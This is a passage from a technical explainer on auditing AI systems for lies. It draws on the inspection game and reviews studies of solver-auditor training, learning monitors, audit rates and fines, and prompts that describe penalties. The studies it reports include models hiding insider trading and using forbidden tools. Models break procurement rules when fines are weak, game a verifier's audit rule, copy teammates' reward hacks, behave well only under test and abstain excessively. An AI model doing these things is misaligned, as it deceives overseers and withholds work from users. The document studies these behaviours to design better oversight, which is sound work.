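Planted errors pose a greater risk to readers of the office's work. The reviewer in the example would miss, on average, 0.8 of the four errors planted in every 100 checks, and each missed error would reach a reader as a false claim the office itself had written. The office therefore has to record every planted error and have a program restore the original claim before release, whether or not the reviewer found the error.

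## Testing whether trained models respond to challenges

The formulas in earlier sections assume that an AI lies less once lying no longer benefits it. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some train models while another model challenges their work, and others tell an already trained model in a prompt how likely an audit is. Training clearly moves models towards the behaviour that is rewarded, but the evidence that they settle at the predicted rates is much weaker. Models that only read about a penalty respond erratically.

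### A solver and an auditor trained in turn

Agarwal and colleagues, who derived the solver-auditor version of the equilibrium, also ran the most direct experiment. They began with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an old coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver read a programming problem and either wrote a program or abstained. The auditor could then challenge the program with a one-line test. The benchmark's own tests determined whether the program was correct.

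Training ran for 80 rounds, each with four steps:

1. A controller chose one of eight reward tables for the round.
2. The solver trained for 75 steps while the auditor stayed fixed.
3. The auditor trained for 75 steps against the new solver.
4. Both models attempted held-out problems, and the controller used their score to update its estimate of the table it had chosen.

The score gave 1 point for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a caught error and 0.1 for an abstention. It subtracted 0.3 for a false alarm and 1 for an uncaught error. The controller favoured tables that had scored well recently but kept trying the others.

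Wrong answers on the held-out problems fell from 61.9% of samples to 28.6%. In three comparison runs, they stayed near the starting level, ending at 59.8% with the default reward table held fixed, 60.8% with rewards of 0 or 1, and 62.2% when the solver trained alone.

Most of the improvement came from abstention. Agarwal and colleagues also forced the trained solver to answer every problem, and tested it on 400 newer contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

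| | Held-out problems | Newer contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before training | 61.9% | 85.3% |
| Wrong answers after training, with abstention | 28.6% | 56.8% |
| Wrong answers after training, without abstention | 58% | 85% |
| Wrong answers on the problems it would have skipped | 86% | 99% |

The forced answers are not strictly comparable with the others, but they suggest that the solver learned when to abstain and barely improved at writing programs. Its abstentions are still useful to an overseer, because nearly all the answers it withheld would have been wrong. It solved fewer contest problems overall than the model trained with simple fixed rewards. It also scored below the untrained model on those problems, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to its many abstentions.

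### How much the challenges contributed

The experiment doesn't show that the auditor's challenges caused the change. The benchmark tests determined whether each program was correct, so the solver's reward never depended entirely on the auditor. Even under the default table, the solver got 0.1 points for a wrong program that the auditor missed and 1 point for a correct one. Two other tables, which the controller used in 20 of the 80 rounds, took points away for a wrong program whether or not the auditor caught it. Another table gave 0.55 points for abstaining. Under that table, if the auditor raises no challenge, the solver does better by abstaining whenever it is less than 50% sure that its program is correct. None of the comparison runs varied the solver's rewards with the auditor switched off, so the changing rewards might have taught the solver to abstain even without audits.

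Rewards for abstaining can reduce correct answers as well as wrong ones. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the solver alone and gave it 0.1 points for each abstention, it abstained on 97.5% of samples. Wrong answers fell to 1% of samples and correct answers to 1.5%.

In the run with the default table, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time by the 46th round. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with the inspection game, in which an auditor stops looking once good work becomes common. That may be right for the training problems, but about 60% of samples on the held-out problems were still wrong, and speaking up should break even when about 50% are wrong. The default table also deducts 2 points for a malformed test, so the auditor may have gone quiet because it was bad at writing tests.

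There was only one main training run per method, and results in this kind of training can vary a good deal by chance. Running a program is also an unusually easy and accurate way to reach a verdict, whereas most overseers rely on noisy verdicts. Finally, the experiment counted the solver's errors but didn't test whether the solver knew that the programs it got wrong were wrong when it submitted them. It seems to have had some idea of which programs would fail, since it abstained on the right ones.

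### Why learning can circle the equilibrium

Even if both sides respond to their payoffs, their rates may never settle. In the starting case of the inspection game, the equilibrium is 5% lies and 10% challenges. At other rates, a lie gains the AI an average of 1 − 10q, where q is the challenge rate, and a challenge gains the overseer an average of 20p − 1, where p is the lie rate.

Suppose the AI and the overseer each adjust their rate in proportion to their gain, at the same speed, starting from a deception rate of 8% and a challenge rate of 10%. At first the AI has no reason to change, but challenges are profitable, so the overseer makes more of them. This makes lying unprofitable, and the deception rate falls. It keeps falling after it reaches 5%, because the challenge rate is still above 10%. Challenges now lose money, so the overseer cuts back until lying is profitable again. The deception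 rate swings between 2% and 8% and the challenge rate between about 6% and 14%, and each averages its equilibrium value.

That calculation assumes infinitely small adjustments, but real training takes finite steps. When both sides step at once, each responds to the other's old rate. If each changes its rate by a hundredth of its gain at every step, the swings grow by more than half each cycle, until one of the rates reaches zero. If the two sides take turns, as the solver and auditor did, the swings in this simple model neither die out nor keep growing. Agarwal and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad family of learning methods, a mixed equilibrium of this kind cannot be a stable resting point.

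When a developer stops training and releases the model, its deception rate stays at the level it had reached in the cycle, which in the example could be 2% or 8%. The developer should therefore measure p at several points in training, and again on the version it releases.

Agarwal and colleagues vary the rewards because the outcome they want, an honest solver and an auditor that rarely needs to act, is not an equilibrium. But models change gradually, so a controller can adjust the rewards before either model drifts far from that outcome. For instance, it can switch to a reward table that gives 1.7 points for a catch instead of 1.

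The controller's final estimates for the eight tables were within 0.02 points of each other, and the default table ranked third, although training with that table alone had failed. This could mean that changing the rewards mattered more than any one table, or that the run with the fixed table happened to go badly. Changing tables too often seems to hurt. In another set of single runs with about the same total training, results were best with 40 long rounds, worse with 80, and worst with 160 short rounds.

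### Monitors that learn and audits that vary

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained the challenger for a different reason, to stop the AI from learning the challenger's weaknesses. In their game, an agent does a task and the challenger, called the monitor, reads everything the agent did. The monitor must name a deceptive act, quote the evidence and explain the connection. A fixed language model, the verifier, checks that the quotations are real and then judges whether they support the accusation. The monitor gains points for exposing deception and loses points for inventing or missing it, while the agent loses points for each accusation the verifier upholds.

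In one task, the agent answered questions by searching and had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. In another, the agent played a professional hiding a motive or a mistake, and a user asked about what it was hiding. When rewarded only for task success, all three agents learned to use the forbidden tool almost every time. The table compares a frozen monitor with one that kept training.

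| Agent | Forbidden tool use, frozen monitor | Forbidden tool use, trained monitor | Deceptive replies, frozen monitor | Deceptive replies, trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 48.0% | 0.0% | 60.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 97.3% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 24.8% | 0.0% | 96.6% | 7.2% |

With another kind of fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply, because training reinforced deceptive answers that got past the monitor. In terms of the inspection game, the detection probability d fell as the agent learned. Once it had adapted, a smaller monitor with 3 billion parameters worked about as well against the largest agent.

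Li and colleagues describe deception as near zero in every task, but in the role-play it was still 6% to 9%. Another language model labelled those replies, and its labels matched people's on 93.3% of a sample, so labelling errors could account for much of the remaining deception or could have hidden more of it. The experiment also provides little evidence about the cost of challenges, because the monitor read every episode without penalty and lost points whenever the verifier decided it had missed something, so it never had a reason to stop looking.

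In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the audit rate and the fine while training models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to please an automated judge that was easy to fool. In an audit, a better judge rescored the answer and fined the model if the first judge had overrated the answer by too much. The expected fine was held constant, so rare audits carried heavy fines and frequent audits carried light ones. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% improved the quality of answers by about 4 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons, and rare, severe audits were barely better than none. Under Becker's theory, audits with the same expected fine should deter equally.

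This supports the earlier warning that very rare penalties train a model unreliably. But part of the benefit of more frequent audits probably came from more accurate feedback, since each audit also replaced the bad judge's score with the better judge's. The outcome measured was also answer quality rather than lying itself.

Random audits were as effective per audit as audits targeted at suspicious answers. Under targeted audits, Wang and colleagues found slightly more answers than expected just below the level of suspicion that would trigger an audit, which is an early sign that models learn to stay under a predictable threshold.

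Their clearest evidence about lying comes from changing the gain g, the reward for a lie, which changed how often the models lied. They asked 300 questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Before this training, the two models they tested invented details in 83% and 95% of cases. After training with a judge that rewarded confident specifics, they did so in 97% to 100%. With a judge that rewarded displays of diligence instead, they did so in 17% and 30%. But this increase in honesty again came with a large loss of useful answers, as those models also stopped answering 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions, usually explaining how to look the answer up.

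### Telling a model about the risk

Researchers can test how a model responds to an audit by describing one in the prompt, without training the model. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure from its manager. It traded on an illegal insider tip and then hid the reason from the manager. In brief follow-up tests, they varied the apparent risk of getting caught, among other things.

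*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants. A regulation required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one cost $2,800. Some prompts also described enforcement, from an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine to a "likely" one with a $7,200 fine. The table shows how often a model obeyed when the prompt stated the rule as a command.

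| Model | No penalty mentioned | Unlikely audit, $2,400 fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| Five others | 100% | 100% |

Mentioning a weak penalty made seven of the models less obedient. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The violation makes financial sense because it saves the company $2,400, which it keeps even if an inspector catches it. A $2,400 fine would therefore deter the company only if an audit were certain.

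Comparing expected costs doesn't explain the rest of the results. When the prompt described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine but said that the rule was optional, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time, although a certified supplier would have been cheaper on average at any audit rate above a third. Because the audit rate and the fine rose together, the experiment cannot show which of them the models responded to.

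A model may also fail to work out what an audit rule implies. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. A verifier could check a few of these reports by changing one part at a time and seeing whether the answer changed. If it mainly checks the parts that a model rates as important, an honest report leads to more checks, and small errors in those checks lower the model's score. The model can avoid all checks by rating every part as unimportant.

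When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the models nearly always hid their reasons under that rule and nearly always told the truth when checks were independent of the report. When the prompt described only the rule, they adapted much less. For a perfectly calculating agent, making 10% of the checks independent of the report was enough to restore truthful reporting in about 98% of cases.

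Both results are reasons for the research office not to rely on the instructions to deter lies. Announcing a 12.6% challenge rate might have no effect, and stating a low risk could make some models lie more.

### When an agent sees a rejected cheat

Many systems now use teams of AI agents that read each other's work, so when one agent's claim is challenged, the others can learn from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test what they learn from such challenges. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and an honest agent could report the fault.

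Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

Most agents still copied a cheat when it was marked "rejected". In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record still cheated. In the closest thing to a test of penalties, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, and copying fell from 96% to 68%.

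These agents had fixed weights and could not learn from their own penalties, so the experiments don't show that penalties fail in training. The agents saw a teammate's punishment only as text, and the same record included code that passed a test honest code could not pass. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

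The results do make it more valuable to catch a lie early, because an accepted lie in a shared record can produce more lies, and a later verdict undoes only part of the damage. In such a system, b should include the copies that a catch prevents. Vaid has not tested whether deleting rejected work from the record stops the spread, but doing so should take little effort and might help, since agents that saw only honest work rarely cheated. Warnings also reduced cheating, especially before the system had accepted the cheat. When the cheat carried no label, one honest agent's message in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18.

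### A procedure for testing a scheme

None of these experiments varied all the quantities in the inspection game. An organisation that wants to know how its own model responds can find out in five steps.

1. Prepare a hidden sample of tasks for which it knows the truth, and keep them out of training. For the research office, some statements should have a source and others should have none, so that the honest response is to admit it. *Fixed or just hidden?* gives a reason for including the second kind. In *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), a theoretical model, penalties produce honest work on tasks the AI can solve and concealed cheating on those it can't, unless honest reports of failure earn enough.
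2. Ask the model for the same facts in a neutral setting, to separate lies from honest mistakes.
3. Train several copies from the same starting point, changing only one of c, q, F and a at a time. Repeat each condition, because a single run cannot separate the effect of a penalty from luck.
4. Record deception, abstention, false accusations and undetected errors at regular intervals, and not only at the end.
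5. Compare the model's behaviour when it expects a challenge with its behaviour when it doesn't.

The third step needs two versions. An assistant never sees the overseer's costs, so changing c or a can affect the assistant only if the overseer can respond by challenging more or less often. The table gives the predictions for the research office, where the equilibrium is 10% lies and 12.5% challenges.

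| Change | If the office fixes the challenge rate | If the overseer adapts |
|---|---|---|
| q rises from 6% to 18% | Lying stops paying | Does not apply |
| F rises from 9 to 19 | Lying stops paying if q is fixed at 9% | Deception stays at 10%, challenges fall to 6.3% |
| c falls from $10 to $5 | No change | Deception falls to 7.5% |
| a falls from $10 to $0 | No change | Deception falls to 5.2% |

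Detecting small differences requires large samples. Reliably telling 10% from 7.5% takes about 2,000 claims per condition, and telling 10% from 5.2% takes about 480. If a heavier penalty has an effect at first, but the effect fades as the overseer cuts back on challenges, the result matches Tsebelis's prediction. A test that stopped early would miss the fading.

The four measurements have to be read together. A fall in deception means little if abstention has risen to 97.5%, as it did for the solver trained alone. Catches may rise because the challenger disputes everything, in which case false accusations will rise too. The office should count undetected errors with a checker not used in training, since the model may have learned to get past the usual one. In the example in *Fixed or just hidden?*, the training monitor catches only 10% of concealed cheating. With an independent monitor that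 catches 60%, an audit needs 48 cases for an 80% chance of revealing the cheating that remains. With one that catches 30%, it needs 175.

The last step matters because a model may recognise a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 tests followed by 10,000 real uses. A model that misbehaves at random in 1% of cases has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing every test, but a model that can tell tests from real use can pass them all and misbehave afterwards. Its perfect record is therefore no evidence of honesty.

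The office can give the model two matched sets of tasks, one with signs that someone will check the work and one with signs that nobody will. If the model lies in 2% of the first set and 15% of the second, its honesty depends on expecting a challenge. Equal rates are less informative, because the model may not have believed the signs. Real work provides a better comparison. The office draws its 126 random challenges each week only after the assistant has submitted its claims, so the assistant cannot know which ones someone will check. Eight weeks of challenges produce about 1,000 verdicts. If these imply far more false claims than the hidden sample did on similar tasks, the office should trust the verdicts.
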